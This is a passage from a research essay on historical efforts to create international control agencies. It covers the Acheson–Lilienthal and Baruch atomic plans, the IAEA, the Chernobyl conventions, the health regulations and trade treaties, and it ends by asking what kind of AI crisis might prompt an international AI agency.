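General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. He was counting on an American effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and because that effort was secret, few people could check his reasoning. Bush and Conant disagreed with him, but the project's secrecy rules kept their view from spreading. Anyone who believed Groves had little reason to hurry into an agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

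### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

Lilienthal's group visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos while Oppenheimer taught the others the physics. At first they expected only to list the options, with the strengths and limits of each. After about a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

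The Acheson–Lilienthal report first considered the idea most people had in mind, in which governments would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. But a power programme and a weapons programme share most of their steps. Both need uranium ore, refineries, and plants that either concentrate the isotope uranium 235 or make plutonium in a reactor. An inspector would therefore have to judge what the owner of a lawful plant intended to do with its product.

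The consultants also thought that relying on inspection alone was unworkable in practice. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes, would need 300 inspectors if a national government ran it. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Able people would not want such a job, and those who took it would soon fall behind the science. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating would also have a strong motive to cheat first. The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security", although they wanted it as part of a larger system.

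The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed taking all dangerous atomic activities out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority, set up under the UN, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and do all the mining. It would run the refineries, the isotope separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. The plan started with uranium because it was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield an explosive, but only with uranium.

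Giving the Authority the sole right to mine uranium would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Any other mine would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would not have to trace the ore to find out how it was used, as they would if nations could lawfully mine uranium for peaceful purposes. If the Authority suspected a violation in a place it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to request access.

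Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and eventually power stations that ran on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants calculated that for each kilowatt a licensed power station produced, the Authority's own reactors would have to produce about one kilowatt while making the fuel. So if atomic power became important, an international monopoly would own roughly half of it.

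The proposed agency would own material for bombs but have no army, and the consultants accepted that it could never hold a plant by force against the host country. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones within reach. In 1946 all the important plants were in the United States, so carrying out the plan would have meant building some in other countries. The consultants thought that nations which feared the Americans would feel safer only when this happened.

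The last part of the design was the transfer from American to international control. The United States would first release enough theory for other delegations to understand the proposal, then most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, then industrial know-how, and finally knowledge of how to build the bomb. The committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped rival up to one year of a five-year programme. The Authority would take physical control of raw materials first, then production plants, and finally explosives. The consultants fixed only the priority of raw materials, since they thought the whole system depended on it, and left the rest of the timetable to negotiators.

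The Acheson–Lilienthal report also did not specify at what stage the United States would have to stop making atomic weapons, although no nation would legally own them once the plan was in full operation. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it never explained whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or passed to the UN. They think this was probably deliberate, since some Americans wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the UN to keep them for policing.

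The consultants also did not settle how the Authority would vote, which UN body would oversee it, or how it would compensate countries for their ore. By the definition used here, their text was only part of a blueprint, because it covered powers and duties in detail but membership and decision rules only thinly. They called it "a place to begin" because they thought questions of organisation should be answered through international discussion. White had taken a similar view of his fund, but here it meant leaving the most contentious clauses for somebody else to write.

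### The bet on denatured fuel

The consultants considered licensed power stations safe mainly because the Authority would denature their fuel by mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still run a reactor but could not be made into an effective bomb by known methods. Because the two isotopes behave alike chemically, a government would need a large and sophisticated plant to separate them. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

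Denaturing was Oppenheimer's idea. The Acheson–Lilienthal report acknowledged that a country could remove the denaturant and that better bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable, but newspaper readers missed these qualifications. Other scientists criticised the plan for relying on denaturing, as did Groves, though he had signed the committee's covering letter.

He then convened a panel of twelve Manhattan Project scientists. Their statement appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued on 9 April, twelve days after the department published the plan. The panel estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. If a country already had such a plant, the delay might be only months. In some cases denaturing would weaken a bomb without preventing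 it. The panel still expected the technique to help as one part of the plan, but said it could not remove the danger by itself. Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, another of the consultants, signed the statement.

Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out, and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. Their judgment fits plutonium better than uranium. The unwanted isotopes in reactor plutonium make a bomb harder to design but do not rule one out. Uranium 238, however, can dilute uranium 235 enough to make a bomb impractical, and most power reactors now run on such a mixture. Enrichment can reverse that dilution, and enrichment plants have become far smaller and easier to hide than the ones at Oak Ridge. The consultants had warned that the size of those plants was "not a law of nature".

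The plan failed before the mistake about denaturing could matter. If it had gone ahead, the Authority would have had to run almost every power reactor itself or fall back on inspecting national plants, an approach the consultants had rejected.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report sought arrangements that would hold for the next decade or two, but it also assumed that rich uranium deposits occurred only in very special geological conditions. By the 1950s, uranium had proved more abundant than anyone had believed, and control of all the mines no longer looked workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory. The report drew on unlimited access to the secret facts, yet two of its central technical assumptions were in doubt within about ten years. Compute thresholds in an AI treaty could become outdated faster.

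### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Truman wanted someone Congress and conservatives would accept. Baruch got the power to shape policy as well as present it, and said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he also wanted to limit the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word, and to protect private business in the nuclear industry.

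Baruch presented his version on 14 June. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, submitted a three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). The table compares the three plans.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | The Authority owns or leases deposits and does the mining | The Authority has "dominion", in a form that may vary by deposit | No international ownership |
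| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they make | No international ownership |
| First step | Survey and control of raw materials | Full information on raw materials, then control | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Existing American bombs | No date and no stated fate | Disposal under the treaty once control is working | Destruction within three months |
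| Punishment | Left to later negotiation | Agreed penalties, swift and certain | Each country punishes violators under its own law |
| Veto | Left open | None for violators | Kept |

In his speech *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept most of the original design, including the international monopoly on dangerous activities, the Authority's lead in research, the spread of plants among countries and the transfer by stages. He departed from it most clearly on enforcement. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no veto should protect a country that broke its promise. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

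Baruch's wording gave business a larger role. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" where the consultants had generally asked for ownership, and he wanted as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as shifting mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is vaguer and would have allowed several arrangements.

They also count the early survey of resources among Baruch's changes and call it a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. This objection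 is strong, but it also applies to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job.

Gromyko's plan reversed the order. Countries would first give up their atomic weapons, which only the United States had in 1946. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of information and see that members kept the agreement. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans on methods of war that had failed, going back to the poisoning of wells, according to *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL*, a New Zealand press report from that July in Papers Past. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think Moscow did not expect the Americans to accept the proposal and made it largely for propaganda. Even so, it remained, in essence, the Soviet position for years, according to a US government chronology in ICAAD's collection.

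### The vote of December 1946

On 5 December Baruch introduced a resolution meant to force a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December the commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss's (1946) dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune, called the result a triumph for the American plan.

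The victory had little value because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and strong reasons to use it. The commission stopped work in 1949 without an agreement.

Kihss also reported that punishment was the only major disagreement. This was too hopeful, because on the same day Gromyko repeated his demand for a separate and early ban on atomic weapons. But the two sides had moved closer on some matters. Gromyko accepted that inspectors should work under their own rules and that the control body should take everyday decisions by majority vote. He would not accept that a majority could order sanctions against a great power.

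### Would a different text have succeeded?

Earlier drafting would have brought the plan to Moscow at a better time. While the consultants were writing in February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist, the Soviet Union missed a deadline over Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. A plan ready in September 1945 would have come before all of this. More time would also have allowed more criticism. American scientists, the obvious critics, spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy at home and gave the international plan less attention.

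Late drafting explains the weak points in the text better than it explains the Soviet refusal. Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, so a draft ready that autumn would probably have been too late as well. The United States would have had to approach him before Hiroshima, as Bohr wanted, and neither Roosevelt nor Churchill was willing to do that.

Oppenheimer put more blame on Baruch's changes to the report. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and thought the United States should have dealt with the Soviet leaders directly and at the highest level. Summerscales adds that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once.

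Baruch's attack on the veto looks like an avoidable mistake. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both pointed out that removing the veto would have little practical value. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, even by going to war, regardless of any UN vote. But Baruch had emphasized the point so much in public that he could hardly give it up.

Replacing the Baruch Plan with the original Acheson–Lilienthal report would have removed a Soviet grievance, but the main Soviet objections applied to both. In its first detailed attack, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition, which the original report also allowed. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and the report's plan would have brought in geologists, mine managers and reactor staff. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn,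 who advised Gromyko's delegation, expected that any international authority would in reality be American.

The remaining explanation is that American and Soviet interests conflicted. The Soviet government feared that inspection would expose its plants and mines to attack, and the Americans would not give up their bombs without inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any arrangement could have given the United States enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. American support was also weak. Many officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without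 necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several sufficient causes, so removing one would not have saved the plan. The changes they think might have produced an agreement are all large, and better drafting is not among them. They include Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, rough equality between the United States and the Soviet Union in conventional and atomic forces, and far less rivalry in Europe and Asia.

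The comparison with the IMF suggests that a sponsor's power helps a proposal only if it can sway the governments whose consent is needed. American power settled the argument at Bretton Woods because other countries needed dollars, and the IMF could open without the Soviet Union. An atomic authority would have had little point without the Soviet Union, and the United States could offer Stalin nothing that he valued as much as a bomb of his own.

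Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against learning too much from the outcome, because this is a single case and one large shock to the decision-making could have changed it. This is in some tension with their claim that the outcome was overdetermined, though the two are compatible if the shock has to be as large as Stalin's death. They recommend studying individual episodes instead, and one of these is more encouraging for people who draft early. In under five months, five consultants produced a scheme for international ownership of a whole industry, and the only government with atomic weapons adopted most of it as policy. A shock can evidently make governments take up designs they would normally dismiss, though in this case it did not make them agree on one.

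### What came back in 1957

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would hold nuclear material and distribute it for peaceful use. The Soviet Union first dismissed his wider programme, Atoms for Peace, as propaganda, but later helped to negotiate the agency's statute, which governments approved in October 1956. The agency, named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), began work in 1957. Summerscales describes the IAEA as a weaker version of the Authority, because it only regulates what the Authority would have owned.

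Several parts of the 1946 designs are recognisable in the statute. One agency promotes atomic energy and guards against its military use, as the consultants had wanted. Its inspectors have a right of access to places, records and people, but only in projects that the agency assists or that governments place under its safeguards. If it stores fissionable material, it must avoid large concentrations in any one country or region, a weak version of the strategic balance proposed in 1946. Its governing board votes without a veto and reports violations to the members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, the same three recipients named in the commission's report of December 1946.

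The 1957 settlement dropped everything that would have taken atomic energy out of national hands. Governments kept their mines, plants and bombs. The agency can withdraw its help or suspend the privileges of membership, but any further punishment is up to the Security Council, where the great powers still have a veto. On punishment, the settlement is closer to what Gromyko said he could accept than to what Baruch demanded.

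It is hard to say how much the earlier drafts contributed, because an agency that distributed nuclear material would have needed inspectors anyway, and similar clauses do not prove that one set of drafters copied another. The consultants' warning about inspection also remained relevant. India and Pakistan both received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons, although most countries with reactors have not built them.

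Governments could still build on the IAEA's statute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and the IAEA's inspections then covered far more than its founders had agreed to. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, governments already had an agency in which to negotiate.

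## Did ready texts make a difference in other crises?

Governments also had existing texts to negotiate from after the Chernobyl explosion. In 1984 and 1985, the IAEA had published two short sets of guidelines on how countries should warn and help one another after a nuclear accident. Five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two binding conventions that follow those guidelines closely.

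This was by far the fastest agreement in the table. Lead time ends at the shock if there was one, and several of the dates are debatable.

| Case | Lead time | Existing institution | From shock to agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | About 12 years, counting model agreements of 1967 | IAEA | No agreement | Voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | 27 months for assistance, 15 for notification | IAEA | 5 months | Two binding conventions |
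| SARS epidemic, March 2003 | About 5 years | World Health Organization (WHO) | 26 months | Binding revision of the International Health Regulations |
| HFC refrigerants, no single shock | 4 to 6 years | Montreal Protocol | 11 months from the decision to negotiate | Kigali Amendment, in force since 2019 |
| End of the Second World War, August 1945 | Minus 13 months | None for trade | 31 months | Havana Charter, never in force |
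| COVID-19, January 2020 | About minus 3 years | WHO | 64 months | Pandemic Agreement, adopted without a key annex |

Early drafting looks useful on this evidence. Three of the four cases with a text ready ended in a binding agreement that took effect. Of the two that started late, one produced a charter that never came into force, and the other took more than five years to produce an incomplete treaty. But all four early texts belonged to an existing institution, so the table can't separate the effect of having a draft from the effect of having an organisation with staff and members already in place.

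### Three Mile Island

The IAEA had had a plan since 1959 to arrange help for any member after a radiation accident, according to Watanabe in *Multilateral conventions*, and four Nordic countries signed a mutual assistance agreement with the agency in 1963. Three IAEA lawyers write in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, that work in the mid-1960s led to a draft emergency assistance agreement open to all, but that the agency eventually judged such an agreement unattainable. In 1967 the agency circulated model agreements that pairs or groups of countries could adapt.

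On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactive material escaped and no other country suffered harm, although about 140,000 people left the area. The accident greatly changed American regulation. The IAEA expanded its safety programme, began sending review teams to plants at their governments' request, and set up a system for reporting incidents.

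The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States also jointly asked the IAEA to convene governments to prepare a treaty on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency assistance. The IAEA's members accepted that a binding agreement would be useful but thought it would take time to negotiate. They decided to develop advisory rules first, which negotiators might later use for a binding text.

After Three Mile Island, there was an institution, a set of model agreements and a group of sponsors that included a superpower, but governments still did not conclude a treaty. The obvious missing element was harm across a border. Other governments could treat the accident as an American problem with lessons for their own plants, and a duty to notify neighbours would not have changed what happened in Pennsylvania.

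The accident did lead to the texts that governments used seven years later. A group of experts met for five days in April 1983 and wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Another group, from 19 countries, met in May 1984 and wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Apart from a technical annex, each is seven or eight pages long.

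Wilkinson and colleagues write that Cold War tensions had blocked binding cooperation on nuclear safety before Chernobyl. That may be true of reactor safety rules, but the evidence is weaker for accident response. Soviet and American experts both took part in the 1984 meeting, and the IAEA lawyers attribute the delay to the time a treaty would need.

### Five months in 1986

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, had detected the radiation on 28 April. The 1985 guidelines dealt with this failure, but they were only suggestions for neighbouring countries that wanted to make their own arrangements.

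On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts. They met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the board's report to IAEA members, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Experts from 62 countries agreed two complete drafts by consensus in under four weeks. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September.

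The drafters had also made it easy for the conventions to take effect. Each needed only three countries to join, and a country that did not require ratification could join just by signing. The notification convention therefore entered into force on 27 October, a month after it opened for signature, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987. The notification convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

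### What the conventions kept from the guidelines

The IAEA later printed both sets of guidelines and the working drafts in a legal volume on the conventions. The table compares the guidelines with the adopted texts to show how much survived. It uses the Centre for International Law's edition of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

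| Subject | Guidelines, 1984–85 | Conventions, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | An actual or potential release that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
| Weather and water data | Conditions "necessary for forecasting the dispersion and dilution of the release" | Conditions "necessary for forecasting the transboundary release of the radioactive materials" |
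| Use of the information | Countries should keep it confidential | Countries may use it freely unless the sender gives it in confidence |
| Control of foreign teams | The host country has overall control, and the assisting side names a person to run its own team | The same, but the assisting side consults the host about whom to name |
| Cost of help | The host pays unless the two sides agree otherwise | The assisting side may offer free help, taking account of the needs of developing countries among other things |
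| Ending the help | Either side may ask for this at any time, after "appropriate consultations" and written notice | The same |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then arbitration | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a country opts out |

The 1984 guidelines have nine sections after the introduction. All nine have a counterpart in the assistance convention, in the same order except for the section on liability. Even small points match, such as the host country's duty to decontaminate borrowed equipment as far as it can before returning it. The notification convention keeps all seven kinds of information that the experts had listed in 1985 and adds several more, including the cause and exact location of the accident.

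The most important change was from "should" to "shall", which turned advice into law. The drafters also extended the rules from neighbouring countries to all parties. In the 1985 guidelines, the practical trigger for a warning was a plant's emergency zone crossing a border, which would not have prompted a warning to Sweden. The conventions also let a country notify others through the IAEA, which must pass the warning on, and require countries to tell the agency what experts and equipment they could lend.

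In the 1985 guidelines, the experts also wanted neighbouring countries to consult one another on emergency plans, hold exercises, agree on compatible protective measures and prepare to move evacuees across borders. The notification convention requires none of this. At the final meeting in August 1986, the Swedish expert said the terms were rather general and that countries might have to settle details, such as trigger levels, in bilateral or regional agreements. Even the assistance convention doesn't oblige any country to help. A country that receives a request must decide promptly and say whether it can assist.

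### The clause nobody had prepared

The hardest argument in Vienna was about nuclear weapons, which the guidelines had not mentioned. Iran proposed requiring states to report accidents with weapons and releases from weapons tests. Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted the requirement to also cover any release serious enough for a government to take emergency measures at home. The American expert told the final meeting that his instructions until the day before had been to oppose including weapons, even implicitly.

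The chairman, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, settled the matter with a new article under which countries "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. The Soviet, Chinese and British experts welcomed it. Sweden's accepted it with great reluctance, and Italy's refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope. Berthold Moser, an Austrian lawyer who analysed the conventions for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA collection, called the lack of a duty to notify in these cases a "regrettable omission".

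The guidelines therefore seem to have settled the clauses that few governments objected to, leaving four weeks to negotiate the one that several opposed. That helped, but the IAEA's lawyers could probably have written usable drafts without the guidelines. They had two months between the board's decision and the first meeting, and they could draw on agreements that European neighbours had been signing on the same subjects since 1977. In that case, the conventions might have come some months later, with less prior agreement among experts from both sides of the Cold War.

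Reactor safety is a useful comparison because it involved the same accident and the same institution. The IAEA had also developed voluntary standards for the safety of nuclear plants before 1986. Yet governments put off a binding agreement, and experts began drafting one only in 1992. They finished the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and based it on general principles and mutual review instead of detailed standards. A duty to notify neighbouring countries of an accident demands very little of a government until one happens, whereas safety rules can require it to rebuild or close its reactors. This difference in demands explains the gap in speed between the two agreements better than the amount of text drafted beforehand.

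### Two rounds of health rules

The International Health Regulations are the WHO's binding rules on the spread of disease between countries. By the 1990s they required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In May 1995 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, asked for a revision.

WHO staff circulated a provisional draft in January 1998. It would have required countries to report syndromes, such as a sudden outbreak of fever with bleeding, without waiting for a diagnosis. Trials showed that this worked badly. By 2002 the staff had turned instead to a duty to report any event that might be a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever the disease.

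Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) then showed why the old list was inadequate. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the regulations didn't require China to report it because it was new and not on the list. The WHO issued a global alert in March 2003. Two months later the Assembly set up a group of governments to complete the revision. The WHO circulated a new full draft in January 2004, and the Assembly adopted the final text in May 2005.

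The shock of SARS clearly mattered, because governments reached agreement within 26 months of it after eight years of earlier work had produced none. The lead time depends on what one counts. The 1998 draft contained a central mechanism that the WHO later abandoned, and the replacement was only about a year old when SARS struck. The 1998 draft was still useful, since trials showed that the mechanism was a bad idea before governments were in a hurry to adopt something. This is probably the clearest example among these cases of the benefit Kingdon's theory predicts from letting a proposal circulate.

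SARS also changed the text of the regulations. The WHO can now act on reports from journalists, doctors and other unofficial sources, and ask a government to verify them. Governments had been wary of this, but the Assembly endorsed the practice in May 2003, during the epidemic.

No comparable draft of a general pandemic treaty existed when the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. Negotiators could borrow from the health regulations and from a 2011 framework for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines, but had to work out most of the rest. The Assembly created a negotiating body in December 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic. The first full draft came in February 2023, and the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025.

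By then much of the urgency had gone. The United States had left the talks in January 2025, when it announced its withdrawal from the WHO. The other governments postponed the hardest bargain to an annex, with a target date of May 2026. In that bargain, countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share some of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Under the terms adopted in 2025, the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

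During the same years, governments amended the health regulations. They began in 2022 with more than 300 proposed changes to the existing text and adopted a package on 1 June 2024, almost a year before the Pandemic Agreement. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries. This seems to support working from an existing text, since the pandemic, the institution and most of the governments were the same in both negotiations. However, the amendments were also less ambitious, and they bind every member that does not opt out within a set period, while a new treaty binds only those that ratify it.

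### An amendment that waited seven years

HFC refrigerants had replaced chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They do not damage ozone, but they warm the climate. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own proposal later that year. The three countries resubmitted versions of it for years, while India, China and other countries objected that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties, or that poorer countries could not afford the substitutes.

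The delay ended without a disaster. In June 2013 President Obama and President Xi agreed to work together on reducing HFCs, and in 2015 India submitted its own amendment. That November the protocol's members agreed in Dubai to negotiate. They adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016.

The final text kept the North American proposal's basic method of reducing production and consumption in steps and relying on the protocol's existing institutions and procedures. The timetable changed more. The 2010 version would have cut HFCs to 15% of a baseline by 2033 in developed countries and by 2043 in developing ones. Under the amendment, most developed countries reach 15% in 2036. Most developing countries reach 20% in 2045, and a smaller group including India reaches 15% in 2047.

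The schedule thus reflected seven years of objections, much as the theory of policy windows would suggest. The case also shows that negotiators can take up an early draft after a gradual political change as well as after a shock. It is less clear that the draft sped up the agreement. The protocol's members already had a fund to help developing countries and long experience of phasing out chemicals, and by 2016 manufacturers had better substitutes to sell. With those advantages, negotiators might have completed a new text almost as fast.

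### A complete charter with no organisation

The Havana Charter is the main example of a finished text that did not produce an institution. It would have created the International Trade Organization as a partner to the IMF and the World Bank. James Meade, an economist in the British government, sketched a commercial union in 1942, but British ministers disagreed about agriculture and trade preferences within the Empire, and talks with Washington moved slowly. The United States published the first full draft charter in September 1946, a year after the war ended.

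Delegates then revised the draft charter in London, New York and Geneva before the final conference in Havana, which ended in March 1948 with a text of 106 articles on tariffs, employment, foreign investment, cartels and commodity agreements. More than fifty countries signed the conference's Final Act, but most were waiting for the United States to ratify the charter. American protectionists thought it opened the country too far, and many business groups thought it gave other governments too many exceptions. In December 1950 President Truman's administration stopped asking Congress to approve it.

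Most of the draft's rules on trade policy survived. In Geneva in October 1947, 23 countries had put them, with a set of tariff cuts, into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was meant to be temporary until the organisation existed. Truman could accept the GATT under powers Congress had already given him to negotiate tariffs. The agreement governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

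The late start probably hurt the trade charter's chances. Congress approved the IMF in July 1945, when enthusiasm for post-war cooperation was high, and by the time it received the charter in 1949 its attention had moved to the Cold War. But trade rules also threatened more American producers than a monetary fund did, so an earlier charter could have failed too. The drafters' most useful decision may have been to separate out a part that could operate without the rest, though they regarded this as provisional.

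### Finance, cyberattacks and COVID-19 compared

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three other shocks, which they chose because the responses differed. They call the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 interventionist. It produced the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked computers around the world and demanded a ransom, led to what they call a networked response, which strengthened national cybersecurity agencies and helped clarify what states consider unacceptable. They call the response to COVID-19 improvised. They attribute the differences to four factors: framing (whether people understand an event as an isolated failure or a shared threat), whether authority is concentrated and accepted as legitimate, whether established channels for coordination exist,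 and whether the main participants' incentives align. A ready text is not one of the four, although the paper recommends preparing treaty frameworks in advance. The financial case fits the factor of established channels particularly well, because the Financial Stability Board grew out of a forum that governments had set up in 1999. But with three deliberately different cases and four overlapping factors, the comparison cannot establish how much any one factor contributed.

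### How much treaties copy

Trade agreements allow a more systematic test, because there are hundreds of them. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?*, Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig (2019) used software to measure how much of the text of several hundred preferential trade agreements matched earlier agreements word for word. Most took a sizable majority of their content from an earlier agreement. At least 100 took 80% or more from a single treaty, and many of these took 95% or more.

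Allee and Elsig found the most copying among governments with few negotiators, which copied to save effort, and powerful governments, which insisted on their own templates. An earlier paper by Allee and Adam Lugg, *Who Wrote the Rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* (2016), compared the text of that agreement, negotiated by twelve Pacific countries, with 74 trade agreements that its members had signed since 1995. The ten closest matches were all US agreements. The overlap with US texts was even greater in some controversial chapters, including the one on investment.

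Most of the American template survived after the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017, before it took effect. The other eleven countries kept most of the text and signed it in 2018 under a slightly different name, but suspended about twenty contested provisions, many of which the United States had wanted.

These studies show convincingly that negotiators seldom start from scratch, so whoever wrote the last text has some influence over the next one. They are weaker evidence about whether a draft makes an agreement more likely, because the countries in the sample had already agreed on a treaty, usually in ordinary times and about a familiar subject. Counting identical words can also mislead. The Chernobyl drafters changed the legal force of a whole text by replacing "should" with "shall", which would barely change the count.

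### The drafts that nobody counts

The near misses that Capoccia and Kelemen wanted counted are hard to find here, because historians usually start from a treaty and work back to its drafts. The IAEA's abandoned assistance agreement of the 1960s is known mainly because lawyers mentioned it in passing when explaining the 1986 conventions. Nobody knows how many similar texts are in the archives of international organisations, so the share that a crisis eventually revived is unknown.

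A list of successes would omit the proposed UN convention on terrorism. India proposed the comprehensive convention in 1996, and governments were already negotiating a revised version when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. The attacks created one of the largest political openings in recent history, and the convention already had a detailed text, a forum and a committed sponsor. Governments have still not adopted it, mainly because they disagree about whether it should cover national liberation movements and the actions of regular armies.

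The same attacks, however, led the UN Security Council to use another existing text. Only four countries had ratified a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism when the attacks took place. On 28 September 2001 the Council adopted a resolution that made some of the convention's main provisions binding on every member state. This case makes preparation look decisive, while India's draft makes it look useless, so neither is enough on its own to judge whether preparation helps.

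Even a complete list would leave a further difficulty, because governments and officials don't choose at random which institutions to prepare. The IAEA wrote its guidelines because some members already wanted cooperation on accidents, and it could do so because it had nuclear experts and lawyers on its staff. Political interest and an existing institution would have made an agreement more likely after Chernobyl even without the guidelines. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 come closest to a controlled comparison, since the agency was the same and only seven years separated them. But the texts had improved by 1986, and the second accident spread radioactive material across Europe, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

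## What kind of AI crisis would open a window for an international agency?

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were both reactor accidents, but only Chernobyl led to treaties. Anyone who expects a crisis to produce an AI agency therefore has to explain what kind of crisis. Writers on AI governance often use the term "warning shot" for an event that makes an extreme future risk obvious without being a global catastrophe itself. The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and geopolitics, compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19 to see when warning shots lead to international agreements.

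It proposes six conditions, counting trusted experts and an existing forum separately: a clear cause, harm across borders, a usable solution, trusted experts, an existing forum, and aligned interests among the main governments. For AI, the last condition mostly concerns the United States and China. A common hope is that their interests would align because both would feel threatened by the same thing.

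### Evidence for the six conditions

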